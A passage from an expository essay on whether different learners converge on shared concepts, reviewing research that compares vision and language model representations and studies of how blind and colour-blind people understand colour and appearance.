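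A coarse observer lacks the data to go the other way. After 500 steps, the correlation between the fast bit's old and new values is about 0.00004, so a learner that observes only every 500 steps would need roughly 600 million pairs of observations before the correlation began to stand out from chance.

Coarse observers can sometimes tell that something exists at a finer scale without knowing what it is like. Trees of one species resemble one another so closely that people could infer that something carries the shared information long before anyone could read a DNA sequence. To learn the sequence, they had to observe at the scale of molecules.

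The defender's reply therefore works only for learners who can observe the scale in question, so shared resolution is a condition of convergence. The pairing of each scale with its concepts might still be universal. Two learners would then agree about the scales both had studied, and either could extend the agreement by studying more. Soto reached a similar position by the end of the conversation. He suggested that capable agents would build tools, such as thermal cameras, to track what they could not at first observe, making their concepts more alike. Wentworth agreed with that too.

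Critics of the hypothesis reply that the scales don't fit together smoothly. Sunlight reflected inside a cup makes a bright curve on the surface of the coffee. In ray theory the brightness along this curve is infinite, but in wave theory it is finite, with fine fringes beside the curve. The fringes are too small to see when the wavelength is tiny compared with the cup, and the pattern disappears when the wavelength is too large. A learner who had mastered rays, and waves only at scales where nothing resembles a ray, could still lack the concept of these fringes.

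This example adds another scale to the list, but anyone who looks at that scale can still find the fringes. The more serious difficulty is that the list may be very long, and learners with limited capacity and different goals may again study different parts of it.

The history of science gives the defenders some support. People evolved to deal with objects roughly between the size of a seed and the size of a mountain, and they now have concepts of microbes, molecules and galaxies. But these observers were all human, and they built instruments whose output humans could read. Their success is weaker evidence that a learner starting at the scale of molecules would develop concepts of trees and chairs.

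## Do models trained on different senses organise the world alike?

Observers who work at the same scale may still have different senses. A camera and a microphone in one room record the same events, but only the camera records the colour of the curtains and only the microphone records a voice behind the door. In the example of the three cameras, the theorems guaranteed agreement only about brightness, which all three recorded. Neural networks trained on images, text or sound may have more in common than the theorems guarantee, and researchers have argued since 2024 about how much.

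### A world in which every sense records everything

Huh and colleagues support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world made up of a sequence of events. Each sense gives every kind of event its own distinct observation, so no sense loses any information. The learner is contrastive: it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best such learner makes the similarity of two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance.

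Suppose robins appear near snow three times as often as they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word, the same ratio holds for pictures of robins and snow, and for the words "robin" and "snow". A learner trained on the pictures and a learner trained on the words will both give robins and snow a similarity of log 3, although neither was trained on the other's data.

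Now suppose the language has only one word, "bird", for robins and crows. The two are equally common, and crows appear near snow no more often than chance. "Bird" then appears near "snow" twice as often as chance, so the learner trained on words uses log 2 for both birds. The learner trained on pictures uses log 3 for robins and zero for crows. More text of this kind won't help the learner trained on words tell them apart, because it never records whether a bird was a robin or a crow.

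Real senses resemble the second case, so Huh and colleagues expect the information that two inputs share to limit the agreement between learners. In a preliminary test, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions and found that the longer versions matched the images better. They also point out that the limit may be harmless. CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, keeps only what the two have in common, yet does well on many purely visual tasks.

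### What two senses can recover together

A separate line of theory asks when a learner can recover the hidden variables behind its observations. Hidden variables are called identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine them, up to harmless relabelling. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that identifiability fails for independent observations from a single source if the hidden variables can combine in any nonlinear way. Two learners could then fit the same data perfectly with quite different hidden variables.

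A second view of the same events can remove some of this freedom. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that a network trained on two altered copies of an image, such as one cropped and one blurred, can recover whatever the alterations leave unchanged. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to data from different kinds of sensor.

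Suppose that a camera and a microphone record the same dog. Daunhawer and colleagues divide everything behind the two recordings into four parts:

- Content, which is the same in both. Here it is the dog's size, which affects how big the dog looks and how deep its bark is.
- Style, which affects both recordings but may change between them, such as how excited the dog is.
- Whatever affects only the picture, such as the colour of the dog's coat.
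- Whatever affects only the sound, such as the wind.

The theorem assumes that the picture contains enough information to determine size, excitement and coat colour, and that the sound contains enough to determine size, excitement and wind. All of these must vary smoothly. Excitement may depend on size, but coat colour and wind must be independent of each other and of everything else. Every style variable must also have some chance of changing between the two recordings.

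The learner has an encoder for each sense, a network that turns a recording into a short list of numbers. Call the recordings x₁ and x₂ and the encoders g₁ and g₂. With very many mismatched pairs to compare, a standard contrastive objective comes down to minimising

average distance between g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂) − ½ × [H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))],

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the encodings spread out. If training succeeds, each encoder's output equals h(c), where c is the content and h is an invertible function. Anyone who knows the output can therefore work out the dog's size, and the output contains nothing about its coat or the wind beyond what size implies.

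The microphone receives no information about coat colour, so if the camera's encoding varied with coat colour, it would often fail to match the microphone's. An encoding that used excitement would also cause mismatches, because excitement can change between the recordings. Only size is left. If both encoders ignored size as well, their outputs would always match but would never vary, and the entropy terms penalise that.

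*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) reaches the same kind of result for sets of several views, with each encoder's output depending only on the variables that all the views share. As with the cameras, adding another sense can remove variables from this shared group but cannot add any.

These results guarantee less than the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. Suppose the recordings share two variables, the dog's size and its age. The theorem guarantees that an encoder recovers the pair only up to an invertible mixture, so the encoder may output size plus age and size minus age. Together these outputs contain all the information about both variables, but neither corresponds to size alone. The hypothesis also requires learners to find discrete concepts, which this kind of identifiability doesn't guarantee.

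Which features count as content also depends on how the pairs arise. When people choose the alterations, as von Kügelgen and colleagues describe, they decide which features the network will treat as irrelevant. If they distort the colours, colour becomes style and the ideal encoder discards it.

Most importantly, the encoders in these theorems learn together from matched pairs, as CLIP does, whereas Huh and colleagues were mainly interested in networks that learn separately. Training an image network alone doesn't push it to ignore coat colour, because its objective doesn't involve sound. The theorems therefore describe what separately trained networks could have in common, but not how much else each network represents or how it organises all of it.

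### Correcting for size

In 2024, Huh and colleagues claimed that language models match vision networks more closely as they get better at predicting text. They measured the match on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, and the best score was 0.16. Language models that more closely matched the vision network DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of such a trend can come from network size. Larger networks usually represent each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. If two networks gave each of 1,024 items 1,024 random numbers, their CKA would be about 0.5. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on the number of neighbours and items, so wider networks don't raise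 it.

Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer one give 384 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their images. They repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions of the data and find the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. They then rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

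They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlations for other scores that compare the whole layout fell similarly, but the one for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Video networks showed the same pattern, except that the smaller ones matched language models poorly however good the language model was.

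The networks' representations also matched only in which items are neighbours, not in how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They say that they found little evidence of global convergence, not that they ruled it out, and the remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

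### Fifteen million items instead of a thousand

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the agreement about neighbourhoods. In a set of about 1,000 items, two networks may give an item the same neighbour because there is no better one. If the set contains only two pictures of cars, an image network and a language model will probably both pair them. If it contains thousands, the image network may pair cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model pairs captions that mention the same make, so their neighbours differ even though both pairings are sensible.

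One study compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLlama, a language model, on 1,024 items, then on 1 million image-text pairs from Wikipedia, and then on 15 million from the web.

| Neighbours per item | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Larger sets don't have this effect on every pair of networks. With one neighbour per item, two sizes of OpenLlama scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every set size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The models in each pair are closely related, so we would expect them to agree. But scores for DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained with different recipes, also stayed much steadier than scores for pairs of one vision model and one language model.

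With ten neighbours among 15 million items, the agreement expected by chance is less than one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues don't dispute this, but argue that two networks with the same representation would agree on neighbours however many items there were, whereas these networks agree on less than 1% of their neighbours.

The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the set, always taking the nearest 1% of items. In a set of 15 million, that is 150,000 items, enough to reflect a broad category such as vehicles or buildings. The original test and the one by Gröger and colleagues also used about 1% of their items, so Koepke and colleagues argue that both detected agreement about categories.

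Whether better language models match DINOv2 more closely also depends on how many neighbours are compared. Among 1 million items, better models no longer matched it noticeably better on ten neighbours, but they did on 10,000. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test on 1,024 items to 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer ones matched vision networks less well than the trend among older ones predicted. The trend partly continued when they used two benchmarks from the original study. The vision networks didn't improve along with the language models here, so their quality could be limiting the match, although the result was the same with four sizes of DINOv2.

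Some of the fall may come from the way the score works, since images and captions can each have many good matches. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions for each image, or 12 images for each caption, the score dropped, which they regard as a flaw in the measure. A set of 15 million web images probably contains many pictures that would suit one another's captions. Near-identical pictures can also raise the score, and most of the matches that survived in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the team's filter had missed.

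### Missing information or different organisation?

A low score could mean that captions leave things out. "A dog on a beach" doesn't mention the breed, the weather or the direction the dog is facing. Koepke and colleagues report that Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) found that agreement between modalities varies with how similar the modalities are and with the balance of shared and unique information, as we would expect if missing information limits agreement. Koepke and colleagues also cite a finding that networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes match language less well.

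To test whether missing information explains the whole gap, Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write new captions of up to about 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They compared each score between vision and language models with a realistic ceiling, the score between two vision networks on the same pictures.

| Measure | What it compares | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
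|---|---|---|
| CKA | Mostly the few strongest patterns of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pictures | The order of all the distances | 51–58% |
| RSA within each category | The order of distances among, for example, pictures of one breed of dog | 77–85% |

Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On the original 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 before levelling off. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, so they were representing the longer captions consistently. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap remains because vision and language models both represent the fine detail but organise it differently.

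They got similar evidence by reducing each representation to its strongest patterns of variation. Agreement between vision and language was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only three patterns, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the others. Models of the same modality order the weaker patterns consistently, so those patterns are not noise.

The within-category result fits less neatly with the idea that models agree on coarse distinctions but disagree on fine ones. Relative to its ceiling, agreement within categories was better than agreement over all the pictures. Agreement between whole categories was also fairly good, with an RSA of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the two vision networks that agreed least. Agreement was weakest when distances within and between categories were ranked in one list. An image network might place a husky in the snow closer to a wolf than to a husky on a sofa, while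 a language model keeps the huskies together. These two models could still rank the distances among huskies similarly and place the average husky in a similar position among the other animals.

Koepke and colleagues describe the result using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt. A tick's Umwelt consists largely of differences in heat, and a bat's consists of echoes. On this view, vision and language models have Umwelten that overlap but aren't the same, and a similarity score measures how well one model's representations translate into the other's without showing that both are approaching a single representation.

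The caption experiment doesn't fully separate organisation from information, though. Even 500 words leave out most of what is in a photograph, such as the exact texture of a wall or the outline of every leaf. The captions were also written by a model that has learned what people usually mention, so the last 250 words may have added few of the details that a vision network uses. The gain could have levelled off because organisation was the obstacle, or because the extra words contained little new relevant information. Koepke and colleagues suggest a better test, which is whether a program can rebuild an image from its description alone. If it could, the description would contain everything in the image, and any remaining gap would have to come from organisation.

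### One set of networks, several standards of agreement

These studies appear to contradict one another. Huh and colleagues report convergence on one model of reality, Gröger and colleagues report convergence only on neighbourhoods, and Koepke and colleagues report agreement about categories but no fine-grained convergence. In the October 2026 preprint *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues propose that the conclusions differ largely because the researchers applied different criteria of agreement to much the same networks.

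A criterion in this sense specifies what to compare, on how many items, how much mismatch to allow, how to choose layers and how to correct for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. For example, one network might put the cat and the dog 1 unit apart, the dog and the horse 2 units apart, and the cat and the horse 3 units apart, while in a second network the same distances are 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The distances have the same order in both networks, so each animal has the same nearest neighbour. But the distances don't match even after rescaling, because the horse is three times as far from the cat as the dog is in the first network and only 1.2 times as far in the second.

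Agreement on all distances is therefore a stronger criterion than agreement on their order, which is stronger than agreement on neighbours. Some pairs of criteria can't be ranked this way, but any two have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest criterion that both imply, so the criteria form what mathematicians call a lattice. The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is at the top of the lattice, because their idealised learners agree on all distances, but their evidence is near the bottom, because they compared neighbours.

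To re-examine Koepke and colleagues' result, Shi and colleagues compared networks on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The median ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. Each doubling cut the score by about a third for vision-language pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision networks, and by under 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Scores based on 10 and 100 neighbours were within 4% of each other when the neighbours made up the same share of the set.

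They take this to mean that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer. Koepke and colleagues say the same about their own measure, so the two teams largely agree. Both find that agreement between vision and language models falls as the comparison gets finer, and that it falls faster than agreement between networks with the same kind of input.

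The disagreement with Gröger and colleagues is more substantial. Their correction depends on the score that the best-matching layers would get by chance, and for CKA this chance score rises with the number of effective dimensions in a layer. If the chance score rises faster than the real score as models grow, the correction can erase or reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models, using the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision networks.

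| Language-model family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, and kept the original data preparation, the corrected trend was positive in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". That seems right, because the trends are fragile. Preparing the data differently changed the mid-layer trends for BLOOMZ from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours, even without the search over layers. Two of the families also had only three model sizes, which would fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

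Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of models and found that vision and language models differ in which things they place closer together. This counts against a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis that the lattice allows, in which the models order all distances the same way and differ only by a stretch, as the two networks in the cat example do. After a simple linear adjustment, allowing any stretch that preserves order explained a median of only 0.12% or less of the difference between the two sets of distances.

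Shi and colleagues also try to predict which criteria separately trained networks will meet. In a small mathematical model, they prove that two learners with different contrastive objectives come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Their simulations confirmed this, but nearly all the pairs agreed on the full order only after about 17 billion examples. The prediction failed for real image networks, which disagreed even about neighbours after training on 500,000 images. The lattice is useful for sorting the evidence about trained networks, but it doesn't yet explain why they agree as much as they do.

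### Shared categories, learned from shared sources

The evidence suggests that vision and language models agree on broad categories and roughly how those categories relate. It doesn't show that they arrange individual items in the same way. This is a larger problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns whole representations, than for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires learners to have a concept of a dog but not to agree on which two dogs are most alike.

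However, most of these models learned from images and text that people put on the web, which could also explain why they agree about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues say that the category-level match is "expected from overlapping internet data". The tests have a similar bias because ImageNet sorts its pictures into named categories, and the Wikipedia pairs match images with captions that someone thought suited them.

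## Can a learner acquire concepts that belong to a sense it lacks?

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from one kind of input and could not obtain another. But a person who can't see can ask people who can, and a person who can't sense infrared light can build a camera that does. If either method works well, a missing sense may matter less than the example of the three cameras suggests.

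The philosopher John Locke thought that words could never teach a blind person colour. *Aligning sensations* quotes his 1690 story of a studious blind man who announced that he now understood scarlet, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Psychologists have since tested Locke's claim by comparing people blind from birth with sighted people from the same country. The two groups share a language, a culture and a type of brain, so they differ in little besides sight.

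### What blind adults know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults tested in the laboratory and another 35 tested online. Participants ordered animals by size and height. They also sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers counted how often each group put a given pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts.

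If blind people learn about appearance by remembering sighted people's descriptions, they should do best on the features that are easiest to describe. To measure how easy each feature was to describe, the researchers calculated roughly how likely two randomly chosen words from sighted participants' labels for their piles were to be the same.

| Feature | Ease of description | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | One blind person with the sighted group | One sighted person with the other sighted people |
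|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, although it was by far the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla. Between 30% and 50% of the blind group said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, a sensible guess about mammals. More than half of the blind group said that sharks have scales, as you would expect of a fish, compared with 20% of the sighted group. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

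This method works better for broad categories than for individual animals. Both groups of participants separated birds, sea animals and land mammals, but only the sighted ones put gorillas, bears and sloths in a different pile from pigs and sheep. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern between vision and language models, which match more closely on categories than on the items within them.

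Touch might explain part of the result. Locke argued that blind people could learn a statue's shape from a description because they have felt other shapes, but that they could not learn its colour this way. The researchers say their data can't fully rule out an explanation based on touch. They also suspect that blind and sighted people would agree more about everyday objects than about animals, since people in industrial societies know rather little about animals.

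### Why two lemons match and two cars don't

The same laboratory then studied colour in more depth. Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues (2019) reported results from 20 blind and 20 sighted adults in *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, and Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) published the full study in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Participants named the usual colours of 54 objects, which were natural (such as lemons), manufactured (such as cars), or manufactured with a colour that matters to their function (such as stop signs). Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same type were to have the same colour.

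The blind participants agreed much less about each object's colour. All the sighted participants but only half of the blind ones called bananas yellow and polar bears white, according to Hauptman, Keil and colleagues in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*.

However, the blind and sighted groups gave very similar ratings. Both thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars probably wouldn't. With real objects, the blind group distinguished slightly less between natural and manufactured things. That difference disappeared when the researchers asked about invented objects, which nobody could have seen, so sighted people's memories of real lemons may have caused it.

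Participants also explained why objects have the colours they do. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* gives two example explanations for polar bears, that they are white for camouflage or black to absorb heat. The second explanation has the wrong colour, but the reasoning is correct because dark surfaces absorb more heat.

The blind participants therefore know that lemons have a typical colour, what that colour depends on and what it can affect, but often don't know which colour it is. As with tree species before anyone could read DNA, a learner can know that a latent exists without knowing its value. In this case, language seems to teach people that the latent exists much better than it teaches them its value.

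Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects were paired by similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, only one was a kind of object that people make colourful for a purpose. Both groups expected that object to have more colours, and to the same degree. One blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

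The same researchers gave the task to a version of GPT-4 that accepts only text. Its estimates correlated at 0.50 with blind people's estimates and at 0.50 with sighted people's. An individual blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted reference group, and a sighted person's at 0.72.

On the differences within pairs, GPT-4 matched the blind participants (0.60) better than the sighted ones (0.23, too low to rule out chance). This might mean that learners who depend on language make similar mistakes. With only 30 pairs, though, the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 could also be chance. GPT-4 began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen", although it was supposed to have learned about manuals only by reading.

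### Matching colours without their names

People with atypical colour vision provide a different test, because they see colours but can tell fewer of them apart. Red-green colour blindness affects around 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. People with the condition confuse red with brown or pink with grey, but they grow up hearing the same colour words as everyone else.

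Researchers usually compare how two people experience colour by asking each how similar various pairs of colours are and correlating the answers. This assumes that one person's red corresponds to the other's, which is part of what we want to know. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by taking two unlabelled sets of similarity judgements about 93 colours and searching for the pairing of colours that makes the two sets agree best.

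Suppose one person's judgements place red, orange, yellow and blue at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. All six distances between these colours are different, so if a second person's colours have the same distances but no labels, only one pairing fits. If the colours were evenly spaced, reversing the order would fit just as well, and matching by distance alone might pair red with blue. A correct match therefore shows that the two arrangements are alike and asymmetric enough to tell the colours apart.

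Kawakita and colleagues could align colours in this way among people with typical colour vision, but not between them and colour-blind people. This suggests that the two groups' colours are arranged differently.

A related study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, measured this failure and added GPT-4 to the comparison. Without colour labels, the method correctly matched only 7 of 93 colours (7.53%) between colour-blind and typical people. Between colour-blind people and GPT-4 it matched one (1.08%), no better than guessing. With the labels supplied, the ordinary correlations for the same two comparisons were 0.57 and 0.67. As with vision and language models, the conclusion depends heavily on which standard of agreement is used.

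GPT-4's arrangement did correspond to that of people with typical vision. By this standard, a system without eyes was closer to typical people than people with slightly different eyes were. But IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* mentions that language models in such tests receive colours as hex codes. A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue light a colour contains, so the prompt already includes some of the information needed to arrange the colours.

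The IAI article also objects that a machine could give all the right similarity judgements without experiencing colour. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that people's experiences are the same. It matters less here because the natural abstraction hypothesis is about what information a learner keeps, not what having that information feels like.

### Language models with few senses or none

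The senses contribute more than colour to a concept. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) studied 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. These included emotion, how easily people can picture the thing, and how far they experience it through each sense or through movements of each part of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions the human raters had received, then correlated the models' ratings with the human averages.

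| Ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models did well at judging whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant, with correlations above 0.90, but worse at judging how it relates to the body. A journal version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

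Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to training on images. Across the 18 scales, GPT-4 improved most on those most closely related to sight in the human ratings (correlation 0.77). When they repeated the analysis with a scale unrelated to sight as the reference, the pattern weakened or vanished. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and they acknowledge that little is publicly known about the differences. GPT-4 also matched individual people's taste ratings about as well as people matched one another, which training on images doesn't explain because taste has little to do with sight.

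Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model that learned from images, but Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. A model that accepts only text may still have learned from images. If GPT-4 did, its estimates of how colourful objects are don't show what a model can learn from language alone. If it didn't, vision can't explain why it did better than GPT-3.5.

These models are now old, and *The Grounding Gap* (2026) examines 21 newer ones, including leading commercial systems. It uses a different method, in which people or models list the properties that come to mind for a concept. Earlier research found that people mention sensations, feelings and social situations even for abstract nouns. There was a large and consistent gap between the models and people in how they ground abstract concepts.

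That result makes it harder to attribute all of the models' shortfall to missing senses. If missing senses were the only cause, models should do worst on concrete words, which depend most on seeing and touching. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's median correlation was higher for concrete words (0.65) than for abstract ones (0.56). People may agree less about abstract words, which would lower any model's score on them.

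*The Grounding Gap* also examined Gemma, Google's family of open models, with a tool that separates a network's activity into individual features. It found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. The models may therefore contain some of the structure that is missing from their lists of properties.

### Knowing the relations and applying the concept

Some blind people show a similar gap between what they know and what they use. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables correctly but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018), people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

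A learner can know how a concept relates to other concepts without being able to apply it, that is, to tell whether it fits the thing in front of them. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. But *Consensus Paper* gives the hypothetical example of someone blind from birth trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers, where knowing about the colour circle doesn't help.

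Locke was therefore wrong about relations but right about application, at least when a blind person has only words to learn from. Most of the studies above test relations, because their participants hear or read the names of things and never judge an unlabelled example.

The same gap can appear between two working senses. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight alone after gaining vision. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children aged 8 to 17 who gained sight after treatment. They could tell objects apart by looking, but couldn't connect what they saw with the objects they already knew.

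*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* reports an objection to such experiments. The children may not yet have been able to see the objects as shapes, and may have told them apart by simpler features, such as the number of lines. If so, they failed because they couldn't see well enough, and the experiment doesn't show whether a concept transfers from touch to sight.

### Building a new sense

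An instrument can supply what descriptions leave out. A phone that says the colour of whatever its camera is pointed at would tell a blind person that a shirt is navy. The person may already have learned from language that navy goes with grey, and could then use that knowledge.

The grey camera from the earlier example can also gain a sense. Suppose that light objects give a reading of 8 and dark ones 4, whatever their hue. The learner now puts a red filter in front of the camera. The filter lets through all the light from red objects and a quarter of the light from blue ones.

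| Object | Reading without the filter | Reading with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Light red | 8 | 8 |
| Dark red | 4 | 4 |
| Light blue | 8 | 2 |
| Dark blue | 4 | 1 |

The two readings together identify brightness and hue, so the learner has the same two bits as the colour learner. If the two learners agree in their predictions, the translation theorem covers hue as well as brightness. No filter will reveal whether the object is hot. To detect heat, the learner needs something that responds to it in a way a camera can record, such as the column of liquid in a thermometer.

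In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel used a thermometer to discover infrared light, which people cannot see. He split sunlight with a prism, measured the temperature in each colour, and found that the thermometer warmed the most just beyond the red end.

Soto generalises from cases like this in an argument about thermal cameras, which Wentworth accepted. A learner starts with the states of the world that its senses can distinguish. If simple laws connect those states to ones its senses can't distinguish, it can form correct hypotheses about the latter and build devices to detect them. It then develops concepts for the new variables and uses them almost as easily as if it had sensed them from the start.

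Tracking more variables is sometimes useful, so capable learners keep adding them. Soto gives the example of a person whose survival turns out to depend on the position of one electron. As learners add instruments, the senses they began with matter less, and their concepts become more alike.

The argument relies on an important assumption that Soto states: the same laws govern what a learner can sense and what it can't. Physics makes this assumption fairly safe for infrared light. Soto expected the order in which learners make discoveries to have only a small effect on what they eventually learn, but he wanted more quantitative arguments for this. In his later notes he wrote that the important question is how much convergence there is.

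The argument also covers only learners that can act to test what they suspect. The image and language networks in most studies so far learned from fixed datasets. They couldn't put a filter in front of the camera, so whether they agree or disagree is not evidence for or against Soto's claim.

One essay against the natural abstraction hypothesis argues that a person whose only sense is smell would form different abstractions from a sighted person who couldn't smell. A commenter replied that deafblind people can use all the abstractions that others use, though perhaps with a different inner representation, much as physicists learned about things that no human sense detects. The commenter cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak, and the Tadoma method, in which a deafblind person understands speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat.

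Tadoma works because the movements and vibrations that produce a word carry much of the same information as its sound, so people can recover it by touch. Touch and hearing provide no such information about colour, and Hauptman and colleagues give this as a reason to think that blind people learn about it from language. Tadoma doesn't quite answer the essay, whose imaginary person has no sense of touch. Tadoma does show that a learner can replace one sense with another if both receive the relevant information, as the theorems would predict.

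### Concepts that depend on other concepts

Herschel could interpret his thermometer because he already had the concepts of temperature and of a spectrum in which colours have a fixed order. This leads to the objection that people can't pick up every natural abstraction when they need it, because many concepts depend on layers of simpler ones.

The commenter who raised this objection thinks Wentworth has treated two different abilities as one. When a learner develops a concept for its own use, its goal guides what it observes and which summaries it tries. When it tries to understand another agent's concept, it may not know that agent's goal, and the range of possible goals is vast. The commenter also considers the gas a misleading example, because it has a single obvious set of summaries with no intermediate levels to learn first.

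Studies of blind people are a favourable case for the view that a learner can acquire concepts that belong to a sense it lacks, because blind and sighted people share nearly all their other abstractions. They already agree about animals, surfaces, eyes and why people paint things, and blind people can ask sighted people questions and get answers. Even a blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that people perceive it only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden and that grass was green.

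A learner that shared few of these other concepts would learn much less from being told that lemons are yellow. Instruments would help, but the learner would have to choose which ones to build without knowing what it was missing. Researchers have begun to test the reverse case by teaching people concepts found inside AI systems.

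## What do AI systems learn from data that humans cannot perceive?

An AI system that learns from DNA, simulated atoms or its own chess games has no human photographs or sentences to imitate. If it still forms concepts that people have, that is evidence that the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts. If it forms concepts that are new to people but that people can learn, that supports the weaker claim that any general learner could acquire the same abstractions given the right experience. A signal that predicts well but that nobody can understand would count against both claims. Researchers have found examples of all three, although they mostly look for concepts they already know.

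### Known biology in models of DNA and proteins

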